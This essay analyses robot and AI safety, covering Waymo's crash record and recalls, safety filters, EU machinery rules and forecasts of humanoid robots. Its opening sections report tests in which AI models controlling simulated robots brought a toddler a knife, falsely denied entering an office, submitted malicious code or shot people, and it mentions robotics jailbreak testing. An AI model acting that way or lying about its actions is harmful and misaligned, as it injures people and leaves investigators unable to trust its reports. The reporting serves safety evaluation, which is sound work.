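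*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published in December, offers the most direct comparison of words and actions. It tests five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. When controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, despite knowing or suspecting that it had. An accident investigator therefore couldn't rely on a robot's account of what it did. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these rates don't predict how often such things would happen in a home.

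A software agent has shown a similar gap between words and actions. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found that in replays of the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, though, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

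The two cases seem to have different causes. The Claude models controlling robots often failed to understand their surroundings, and better vision might fix much of that. The software agent could identify the harm and attacked anyway, so better vision would not have helped. A question-and-answer test can expose a model that doesn't know bleach is dangerous, but a high score doesn't show that the model will notice bleach on a real shelf or leave it alone. To find that out, testers need to let the model control the machine and record what it does.

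Even those tests need many runs. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated armed robot with a package to deliver. When a protester stood in the way at the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the person in 21 of 30 runs. In another scene, Gemini 4 Neon shot a man who was beating a worker in 20 of 30. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. The difference is large, but a model that shoots no one in 30 runs of a scene could still have a true shooting rate of almost 10% in that scene.

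### What Waymo's record covers

Driverless taxis provide much better evidence on injuries because they have driven so many miles among ordinary people. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's November recalls covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports more than half a million rides a week, which works out to about 16 per car per day. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than expected of comparable human drivers.

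Waymo did this analysis itself and had to estimate how often people would crash in similar driving. That estimate is uncertain, partly because drivers don't report every crash. But Waymo's cars would still be safer than people unless the estimate were more than five times too high, so ordinary errors are unlikely to reverse the result.

The comparison is much less informative about deaths. At the US rate of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, we would expect human drivers to have about three in 270 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison. Remote staff also advise the cars in uncertain situations, so the record reflects the whole service, not just the driving software. The record can't be applied to humanoids, which have to touch people and objects that a car only has to avoid.

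Injury statistics also miss dangerous behaviour that injures no one. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* says three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions. Another tried to get past a Highway Patrol car holding back traffic. Waymo then halted freeway rides nationwide. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, so these incidents would not have changed its injury-crash rate even though they put road workers at risk.

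Waymo issued two recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals. The second followed a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A car had followed an officer's directions, but then something blocked its view of the officer. The car needed to remember the last signal and wait, as a human driver would, because an instruction to stop still applies when the person who gave it is out of sight. Federal investigators are also looking into a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January.

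### When an update changes the behaviour

A recall of this kind usually means a software update, which doesn't always fix the problem. Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars for driving past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, describes at least eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated the software on 6 November, and within days three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. The update clearly didn't solve the problem, though three incidents are too few to show that it made things worse.

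Waymo's cars have also illegally passed stopped school buses. The company released a fix late in 2025, but most of the violations under investigation happened afterwards. The inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars. A software update can improve a whole fleet or spread the same fault across it overnight, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes independently.

Fellous and colleagues want robots that keep learning as they work, but such robots would be even harder to check. Suppose a kitchen robot learns to grip wet glasses more tightly and then applies the same grip to a child's wrist. Its maker could have tested the original policy thoroughly and still missed the problem, because the robot learned that grip later, in one particular kitchen. Other robots of the same model would have learned different things, so testing one would reveal little about the rest.

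### Control from outside

Many robots depend on a connection to people or computers elsewhere. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The software can treat these as four-way stops, but it sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and Brooks describes how waiting cars blocked intersections across the city. He doubts that this system would work in an earthquake, when the phone network might fail too.

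Nobody attacked Waymo's system, but an attacker who took over a similar connection could deliberately cause more harm. Employees of 1X can already steer Neo, the company's home humanoid, through difficult chores. Someone who stole that access would control cameras and a pair of hands inside the home, and someone who broke into 1X's update system could change every robot at once. People can also try to talk a model into misusing a robot, but Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of such attempts, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

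Researchers have paid less attention to security than to collisions and falls. In *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety. But security and physical safety overlap, because a command that cuts power to a walking humanoid can make it fall, whether the owner or an intruder sends it.

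## Whether rules and reflexes can make robots safe, and what the law requires

A hacker, a faulty update or a model's error can cause a robot to receive a dangerous command. A check just before the motors could block the command whatever its source, unless the hacker had altered the check too. Advocates of neurosymbolic robots want to use explicit rules for this check, and advocates of brain-inspired robots want to use fast reflexes. Both distrust end-to-end policies, in which one trained network handles everything from camera image to movement and engineers can't identify a limit that the robot will always obey.

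### A speed limit that falls with distance

A safety filter is a separate program that checks or corrects a policy's commands before the motors carry them out. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula whose value is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the edge of safety and negative beyond it. For a robot *d* metres from a person, with a minimum distance of *m* metres, the simplest choice is *d* − *m*. The filter then limits how fast that margin may shrink:

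approach speed ≤ *a*(*d* − *m*)

The engineer chooses *a*, which sets how cautious the robot is. With *a* = 1 per second and *m* = 0.5, a robot 1.5 metres from a person may approach at up to 1 metre per second. At a distance of 1 metre the limit is 0.5 metres per second, and at half a metre the robot must stop. At 1.5 metres, the filter passes on the policy's command of 0.6 metres per second unchanged, but cuts a command of 1.8 to 1, the nearest value the rule allows.

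A robot that always moved at the limit would use up about 63% of its remaining margin each second, so in theory it would never reach the minimum distance. The filter therefore guarantees that a robot starting outside that distance stays outside it, however bad the policy is, but only under assumptions that may not hold for a real robot.

The rule assumes that the robot knows the true distance. If its camera overestimates by 30 centimetres, the robot will stop 20 centimetres from the person instead of 50. Engineers can add the largest likely error to *m*, if they know what it is. The rule also assumes that the robot can brake as hard as the rule requires. In the example, it only has to slow by 1 metre per second every second. With *a* = 5, it could approach at 5 metres per second and would have to brake 25 times as hard, which would make its feet slip.

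The simple formula also assumes that the person stands still. If someone 1.5 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, the robot has to back away at 0.4 metres per second to keep within the limit. If a wall behind the robot prevents this, no permitted command is left and the guarantee no longer applies.

### Rules inside a VLA

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, July 2026) builds a rule of this kind into π0.5, which generates each block of movements in ten steps. After each step, the software predicts where the gripper would be after each of the next ten movements and checks its clearance from every obstacle. If the path breaks the rule, the software makes the smallest change to the block that would satisfy the rule, in less than a millisecond. The network continues from the corrected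 block, so it can smooth the detour into the rest of the movement.

The main comparison was with AEGIS, an add-on safety layer from *VLSA* (2025). AEGIS corrects only the next movement, after the VLA has finished its calculation. Both ran in simulation on SafeLIBERO, a version of the LIBERO household tasks with obstacles, such as a wine bottle between the arm and a bowl.

| | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed | Long tasks completed |
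|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 18.7% | 50.9% | 35.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS | 77.9% | 68.1% | 43.8% |
| π0.5 with guidance during generation | 82.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |

On its own, π0.5 finished 50.9% of its tasks but avoided collisions in only 18.7% of runs, so in at least 32% of runs it finished the task but also hit something. The task success rate alone would not show these collisions. Guidance helped most on long tasks. AEGIS corrects late and sharply, which can push the robot into positions unlike those in its training, and this can happen more often during a long task.

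The guided robot still collided with something in about one run in six, although the simulator supplied the exact position of every obstacle. The rule protects only the gripper, so the forearm can still hit things. The software also treats the gripper as an ellipsoid and each obstacle as a sphere. English and colleagues suspect that this rough geometry hurt the guided robot's performance on one task, where it avoided collisions in 46% of runs, compared with 78% for AEGIS. The benchmark judges collisions by where objects end up, so it might not count a touch that moves nothing, even though a similar touch could burn or cut a person. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (September 2026) extends filtering to several parts of the arm and to moving hazards.

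These results support adding rules to a learned policy, but they don't show that robots need neurosymbolic software throughout. An engineer can read and check the rule, but no symbolic planner chooses the robot's actions. The experiment didn't test whether a robot with a planner is safer than a VLA with a filter. Some planners add dangers of their own. TiPToP, the planner described earlier, observes the scene only once, before the arm moves, so it wouldn't react if a child reached into the arm's path.

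### A rule covers only what the robot recognises

The main objection to rules such as "stay half a metre from people" is that they don't protect anyone the robot fails to recognise as a person. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A worker steps out from behind a stack of boxes, but the AI doesn't recognise a person, so the braking rule, though correct, is never triggered.

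An end-to-end policy can overlook the same worker and has no explicit rule to fall back on, so this objection doesn't show that rules are worse than nothing. But it does mean that a proof is misleading if a customer treats it as a reason to remove a fence.

Engineers can avoid the need to identify objects by using sensors that react to anything solid. A laser scanner on the forklift would have detected the worker as an obstacle without classifying them. This works well for a vehicle, which should never touch anything in its path, but a household robot has to touch things to be useful. If the filter keeps the robot's hand away from every object, the robot can't pick up a bowl, and making an exception for bowls requires a way to recognise them.

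Researchers are also trying to give the filter better information. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter guided by the VLA's own attention, meaning the weight the network gives to different parts of the image. This takes little extra computation because the VLA calculates those weights anyway, but the filter may then miss the same things the VLA misses. In *Semantically Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vision-Language Models for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a vision-language model adapts the barrier as the robot moves. A robot could use this approach to keep farther from a toddler than from a chair. A separate model is less likely to make the same mistake as the VLA, though the tests of physical danger described earlier show that such models still miss a good deal.

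A sensible design would probably combine these methods. A scanner would protect people from the robot's legs and torso, a fixed limit would cap the force of its hands, and a model that interprets the scene would assess other risks. Only the scanner and the force limit would have anything close to a proof of safety.

### Fast reflexes below, learned flexibility above

John Doyle, a control theorist at Caltech, argues generally for putting the fixed rules at the lowest level. He calls them "constraints that deconstrain" because a strict limit at a low level gives the levels above it more freedom. Fellous and colleagues, whose workshop Doyle contributed to, use the spinal cord as their example. Its reflexes pull a hand away from pain and correct a person's posture, so the cortex can plan without constantly attending to balance.

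Fellous and colleagues want robots built the same way, with control theory and formal guarantees in the lower layers and learned policies above. They think today's robots tend to rely either on hand-designed layers, which are reliable but inflexible, or on learned controllers, which are flexible but offer no guarantees. In a kitchen robot, the bottom layer might limit grip force and pull the arm back after an unexpected bump, while a VLA decided which bowl to fetch. The maker could then retrain the VLA without having to prove the bottom layer safe again. Fellous and colleagues also want sensors for force, pressure and temperature that trigger withdrawal reflexes, to protect both the robot and the people near it.

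Layers provide a guarantee only if the bottom one is simple enough to analyse. Figure's balance layer, for example, is a trained network, which is hard to analyse. A fixed reflex can also cause harm. A hand that jerks back from a hot pan may throw oil over someone, and a robot helping a frail person to stand must not let go just because it senses an unexpected force. Engineers can add exceptions, but then the bottom layer has to recognise frail people and hot pans, which brings back the perception problem.

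Very little of this depends on neuromorphic chips. If a robot's hand is moving at half a metre per second and can slow by 5 metres per second every second, it travels 2.5 centimetres while braking. Each millisecond of delay before braking adds half a millimetre. Conventional motor loops already run every millisecond, so a faster chip would shorten the stopping distance by half a millimetre at most. Replacing a 30-frame-a-second camera with an event camera could shorten it by up to 1.6 centimetres, which might matter near someone's face. Neuromorphic chips in a robot's skin could also allow reflexes over the whole body instead of only at the wrists.

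But the chips make guarantees harder to obtain. The plug-inserting system's accuracy varied with how its program was laid out on the chip, so an inspector would have to test the exact layout the customer receives.

A bigger difficulty is that a robot may keep learning on its chip after it is sold. A certificate normally applies to the version that the inspector tested, and a robot that learns in its owner's kitchen soon differs from that version. Fellous and colleagues accept that this creates new problems for certification. The obvious compromise is to freeze the safety layer and let only the policy above it learn. A fixed cap on grip force would then apply no matter what the robot learned about wet glasses, although a cap low enough to protect a child's wrist may be too low for holding a heavy pan.

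### Standards for robots that can fall over

A new edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, came out in 2025. According to the website Humanoid Liability, it absorbs an earlier document on how hard a robot may press against a person and replaces "cobot" with "collaborative applications". The new term is better because the same arm can be harmless with a sponge and dangerous with a knife. A force limit applies whatever software moves the arm, so the standard favours light, slow arms and simple limits near the motors more than planners or VLAs.

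ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't cover industry. BSI, the British standards body, gives these gaps as the reason for a forthcoming standard, ISO 25785-1, on robots that balance actively. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines them as robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power. The definition includes humanoids, four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels.

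Progress has been slow. ISO closed comments on a working draft in June 2025 and a year later was consulting on the next version, a committee draft. National standards bodies normally have to vote on a further draft before publication, so Humanoid Liability's estimate of 2027 leaves little time to resolve disagreements. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project for a European version that began in January 2026.

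Until the standard is published, the maker of a walking robot has to make its own safety case, while the maker of a wheeled robot that can't topple can use more of the existing rules. This favours wheeled robots, and so does the customer's simplest precaution, keeping walking robots in separate cells.

Once published, the standard won't cover humanoids in homes either, because the draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A second part, on installing the robots for particular jobs, will come later. For homes, ISO points to ISO 13482, whose current edition dates from 2014. Its replacement, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), is still a draft.

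### The EU's machinery rules from January 2027

Standards are usually voluntary, but the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. In autumn 2026, a webinar notice from the Swedish research institute RISE, *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, still gave that date. The regulation excludes cars, military and police machines, and machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories, so it may not cover some of the humanoids that researchers buy.

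A walking robot will have trouble meeting several of the law's basic requirements. Every machine needs a control that brings it safely to a complete stop, after which the motors must lose power. A power failure must not create a hazard, and the machine must be stable enough not to fall over. A humanoid that collapses when someone cuts the power fails all of these requirements if inspectors read them literally.

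The text allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements, which could include crouching, and doesn't require a stop on a machine where it wouldn't reduce the risk. Where current technology can't meet a requirement, the maker must come as close as possible. A humanoid could therefore comply, but compliance would be much easier to show for a robot on a wide wheeled base.

The regulation also affects the choice of software. If a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" uses machine learning to perform a safety function, the maker can't approve it alone and must have an independent organisation, called a notified body, assess it. The ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation, says that without standards, these organisations are earning accreditation by showing that their staff are competent and assessing test models, among other things. A shortage of notified bodies could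 delay new robots.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that most machine-learning components will probably count, even if they stop learning before sale. Intertek could earn fees from the extra assessments, but its reading fits the regulation's concern with behaviour that is hard to predict. If Intertek is right, a neural network that detects people and triggers the brake will need outside assessment, while a hand-coded speed limit that uses a laser scanner may not. A VLA that only moves bowls could also avoid outside assessment if a fixed filter underneath performs the safety function. The rules would then favour the layered design that Doyle and the workshop recommend. A learned balance controller is harder to classify, since preventing a fall is arguably a safety function.

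Several other requirements bear on the competing designs:

| Requirement in the Machinery Regulation | Likely effect on robot designs |
|---|---|
| A self-evolving machine must stay within its "defined task and movement space" | Suits a planner with a fixed list of actions; awkward for a VLA sold on its ability to do new chores |
| Where relevant, it must tell operators what it is going to do and why | Suits a readable plan; a VLA can state its next step, but its explanation may not match what it does |
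| Neither the machine nor its operator may change safety settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning | Rules out unrestricted on-chip learning in the safety layer |
| Losing a network connection must not create a hazard | Makes it harder to run a robot from a data centre, unless it can stop safely by itself |
| Makers must keep a year of data on software-based safety decisions | Easy for a filter that records distance, limit and command; harder to interpret for a neural network |

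The last requirement would only partly help the driver in Ståhl and Romani's forklift story, who has no record showing why the brake failed. The European Union requires the data only so that makers can prove compliance to national authorities on request, and the requirement doesn't give the driver a right to see it.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act sets further duties for high-risk products, including risk management, checks on training data, human oversight and reports of serious incidents. In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 August 2028. The AI Act will no longer impose them directly on machines, including most robots. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date.

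Ståhl and Romani call the wait a two-year limbo. That is fair for duties such as incident reporting, but the Machinery Regulation's own safety requirements will apply from January 2027, and other high-risk products have the same 2028 date. The text the Commission has yet to write poses a greater risk. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a commentary from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the change as a reorganisation of duties whose effect depends on that text. The amendment also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a "safety component", according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary. Ståhl and Romani fear that any further narrowing could exclude AI-supported brakes.

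Duties on training data could favour robots with small learned skills, because a company can check each of 50 demonstrations of moving a block but can only sample 100,000 hours of recordings. But large companies can better afford these checks, so the rules might favour big VLA makers over small ones without helping neurosymbolic start-ups much. The Commission will also write the requirements while the EU tries to catch up in robotics. Its special envoy for industrial AI presented his first recommendations on 30 November, Bracy reports in *The EU's push to lead in AI robotics gains steam*.

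## How robot forecasts have fared, and what would bring the dates forward

Forecasts of new machines often leave out the time needed for safety approval, among other things. Self-driving cars are the best-documented case. Brooks keeps a chart, compiled in 2017, of 20 predictions about them by major executives. Eighteen named a year up to 2025, and Brooks reports that none of those had come true by 1 January 2026, when some were seven years overdue.

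Brooks's verdict depends on a strict definition, under which a car is self-driving only if nobody helps it. Waymo's cars don't qualify because remote staff sometimes advise them. Passengers can now ride in taxis with no driver, but the service arrived late and is available in only a few cities.

Recent promises have been no more reliable. In October 2025 Elon Musk said Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet to around 60. This lowered target is a reason to discount his dates for Tesla's humanoid robot.

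### Brooks's own scorecard

Brooks published his own dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In most, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. In mid-2026, he settled seven of them early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, which left 19 open. Two of the seven were about robots. He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and none would routinely carry parcels from a van into a house. He now sees no reliable demonstration of either.

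He also predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

Brooks thinks he has been slightly too optimistic overall. For example, he expected electric cars to make up 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027, and in 2025 their share was below 8.5%.

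But a "no earlier than" prediction fails only if something comes early, so anyone who sets distant dates will score well in a field where delays are normal. The informative cases are the early arrivals. Brooks said in 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this". He doesn't count this as an error because people still help the cars, though that distinction would probably matter little to a taxi driver who had relied on the prediction.

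The same could happen with household robots. If a company sells a robot that cleans kitchens with occasional remote help, customers may find it useful years before Brooks's dates, and he could still score himself as right.

### Why wide use lags behind a demonstration

Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad forecasts on confusion between the speeds at which technology is developed, promoted and deployed. A new research idea typically takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Improvements may then follow every six months or so, and hype spreads faster still. Wide deployment is much slower, and it takes more than 50 years of deployment to reshape the economy. A forecaster who sees improvements every six months may assume that deployment will move at the same pace.

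Even software, which costs nothing to copy, often needs 20 years to spread. Linux, the free operating system, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012. Hardware takes longer, as self-driving cars show. Brooks first attended a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987. A 2007 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, persuaded more people that such cars were practical, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars. In 2026 Waymo's fleet is about 4,500 cars.

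Something other than technical breakthroughs may be missing during these years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, his debate with the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, that he visited Starship's delivery robots six years earlier. The robots worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that reliability, repairs and thin profits held them back.

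If household robots took as long to spread as self-driving cars have taken since 2007, they would reach Waymo's current stage in about 2045. One precedent can't fix a date, though. Robots could spread faster because their makers can reuse vision software and chips that car companies had to wait for, and because a slow robot arm is less dangerous than a car at speed. But they could also take longer because they need hands, which cars don't.

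### Neuromorphic promises since SyNAPSE

Neuromorphic research has often met its engineering targets without gaining many users. DARPA's SyNAPSE programme set out to build brain-like hardware that could scale to biological levels. While it was still running, its manager, Todd Hylton, said it had demonstrated all the core capabilities needed for "a new generation of intelligent electronic machines", as R&D World reported.

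In 2014 the programme delivered an IBM chip with a million neurons and 256 million connections. According to DARPA (2014), it drew less than 100 milliwatts and used about a hundredth of the energy of conventional systems on pattern-recognition tests. Defense One's *5 billion-transistor chip functions like a human brain* (2014) said the chip's low power use made it suitable for unmanned vehicles and ground robots. Twelve years later, the clearest use of a neuromorphic chip in a robot is a fingertip with about 200 spiking neurons.

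Europe's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with a ten-year plan for neuromorphic computing. After one year, EPFL's *HBP Summit Showcases Successes of Year One* described the project's chips as rivals to high-performance computers. The project's closing account, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, lists SpiNNaker2 in industrial pilots with Infineon and BMW, which is progress but far short of rivaling high-performance computers.

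In October 2025 the Uptime Institute (2025), which advises data-centre operators, found that neuromorphic systems had not yet shown a clear advantage over conventional ones. It said neuromorphic systems might be widely deployed between 2030 and 2040.

Sales forecasts for neuromorphic chips have also slipped. Kudithipudi (2025) cites an expected market of $556.6 million by 2026. MarketsandMarkets' *Neuromorphic Computing Market* puts the 2024 market at $28.5 million and forecasts growth of 89.7% a year. At that rate, sales would reach only about $103 million in 2026. Another market report, *Neuromorphic Computing's Two-Market Problem*, forecasts growth of 30% a year and cites published estimates for 2024 as high as $6.1 billion, about 200 times the MarketsandMarkets figure. Given this disagreement about past sales, the sales forecasts deserve little weight.

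### A forecast that was too slow

Robot forecasts can also err in the other direction. GESDA's *World-modelling and embodied AI*, another part of the foundation's October 2025 survey, forecasts that by about 2030 researchers will combine vision, sound and language with rudimentary world models in simulated environments. It expects early advances in robot reasoning by then, "with limited grounding in reality".

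Robots were already ahead of much of this forecast. In 2024, π0 combined vision and language on real robot arms, and in April 2026 its successor π0.7 followed instructions in kitchens that were new to it. A reader relying on this page in 2025 would have expected progress over the next five years to come mostly in simulators, although GESDA might reply that its forecast was about world models and that π0 is a policy.

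The same survey predicts that neuromorphic computing will dominate embodied AI by about 2035, which looks far too early. Its errors therefore go in both directions, so a reader can't correct them by moving every date a few years earlier or later.

### The argument that faster research breaks the pattern

A reader of Brooks's essay asked whether generative AI was shortening these cycles. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake about every earlier technology. His answer is good advice on average, but anyone following it would also dismiss the rare case in which something really had changed.

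The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, thinks it has evidence of such a change. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) drew on a report by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

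They forecast two milestones, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. The first is an AI that does research so well that a company would rather fire its human researchers than do without it. All of them think this will probably arrive in 2027. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. They give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

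Several methods give similar dates. Extending recent trends puts the first milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The project's model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These methods aren't independent, because several use the same recent data. METR's range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, is also wide.

The project's record is better than the car executives', but its forecast dates change quickly. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the project's *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. As recently as August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's most bullish forecaster, gave the first milestone only even odds of arriving before 2029. His version of the model put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at less than 4%.

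Neither milestone includes a robot that can clear a table. Kokotajlo, who directs the project, told 80,000 Hours that whoever controls all the AIs in the future "does not need humans". Doing without humans would require machines to take over physical work too.

Cotra, who works at METR, thinks that within ten years AI will more likely than not be able to run its own mines, factories and power plants without people. Lee gives this less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. Cotra suspects that humanoids are held back mainly by their "brains", which better AI could improve quickly. Lee puts more weight on hands, battery life and repairs, because a robot that goes back to the factory every week is useless however intelligent it is.

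### What faster research can't hurry

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* explains why progress in AI research might not carry over to robots. An automated AI researcher can be tested entirely on a computer, but finding out whether a robot algorithm is better takes real-world experiments.

The training method of Zou and colleagues improved real robots much less than simulated ones, so simulation, the obvious solution, may not be enough. Simulators also need good data about touch, which hardly anyone has recorded.

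Suppose a new robot needs ten years of work, with four spent on research that AI can speed up and six on building factories, running trials and getting approval. If research becomes ten times faster, the total falls only to 6.4 years. If research takes eight of the ten years, the same speedup cuts the total to 2.8. Lee's view of robots resembles the first case, and Cotra's resembles the second.

Robot factories may take less time to build than sceptics assume. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a new one takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that reduce a motor's speed to increase its force. The current supply of reducers would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids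 a year, roughly 30 times the number made in 2025.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots suddenly become very useful at the end of 2027. By the end of 2030, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. Manufacturing would therefore delay wide use by years, rather than the decades in Brooks's examples. But the estimate assumes that robots become useful rather than predicting it, and it leaves out robots that help build more robots.

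Some promises are also easy to reject using these figures. Brooks mentions a humanoid company's chief executive who expects robots in 10% of US households by 2030, or about 13 million homes. If annual production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 at the end of 2027 to 10 million at the end of 2030, the world would make about 7.5 million humanoids in those three years, too few for those homes even if every robot went to the US.

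Safety trials are harder to shorten. As a rule of thumb, if robots work for *H* hours without a serious injury, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*H* per hour. To show that a household robot seriously injures someone less than once in 10 million hours, its maker would need about 30 million hours without a serious injury. A fleet of 10,000 robots working eight hours a day would take about a year, and a fleet of 1,000 would take about ten. More robots would shorten the trial, but cleverer researchers could shorten it only by persuading regulators to accept simulated hours. A major software update could also force the maker to restart the trial.

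### Which designs would benefit

Faster research could help symbolic planning and neuromorphic chips catch up with learned models on ordinary chips, or leave them further behind. Symbolic planning has more to gain than neuromorphic hardware because it is software. Much of the work is writing predicates and operators, and in Kamale and Berenson's method, AI models already write both. An automated programmer could produce thousands of operators and test the resulting plans in a simulator overnight.

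The same progress could also make separate planners less necessary. The best language models already rival conventional planners, and learned robot models improve when the general models they are built on improve. Explicit rules would probably stay in use longer than planners, because inspectors will still want rules they can read.

Neuromorphic developers could use AI to write the software tools they lack, or to tune systems like the plug-inserting robot. But new chips still have to be manufactured, and software can't make memory cells smaller. Automated researchers will also do most of their experiments on the ordinary chips that fill data centres, so the improvements they find will suit those chips. That would fit Brooks's view that today's neural networks will be displaced slowly.

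More radically, AI might skip today's robots altogether. Cotra thinks very capable AI might develop small, self-replicating machines that are partly biological. These would be far more brain-like than Loihi 2, but neuromorphic chips would have contributed little to them. Nobody has a basis for estimating when they might arrive.

### What forecasting sites ask

Forecasting sites collect probabilities from many people and later score them, so their contributors have less to gain from hype than robot makers do. In July 2026, 112 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 74% that a robot able to learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). Metaculus also has questions about Tesla and about household sales of humanoid robots (*How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally*, 2024).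 Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, hosts *Will 100K humanoid robots be manufactured before 2028?*

| Event | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that learns from video on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 | 74% | July 2026 |
| Tesla able to mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027 | 18% | October 2025 |
| Tesla's humanoid available to US consumers | Median of May 2029 | October 2025 |
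| Humanoids sold for household tasks before 2031 | 3.47 million | October 2025 |
| 100,000 humanoids made before 2028 | 74% | June 2025 |
| 1 million humanoids made before 2028 | 20% | June 2025 |

The first figure has risen from 42% in October 2025. Better robots may explain part of the rise, but Metaculus also lists uncertainty about the resolution criteria among the factors that make a "yes" more likely. The headline question doesn't require the robot to do its new tasks reliably, so a cheap machine that learns badly might be enough for a "yes".

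The estimate for household sales looks too high. If humanoid production rose steadily to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, makers would produce only about 3 million humanoids for all uses from 2028 to 2030. Just 23 people had contributed to that forecast.

Crowd forecasts can also be inconsistent. Manifold gave a 91% chance that makers would build 10,000 humanoids before 2028 but only an 88% chance that they would build 5,000, even though they can't build 10,000 without first building 5,000. The forecast on the Tesla question had risen 15 points in a week to 33% in October 2024, according to Metaculus' *Will Tesla be able to mass produce humanoid robots* (2024), but a year later it was 18%.

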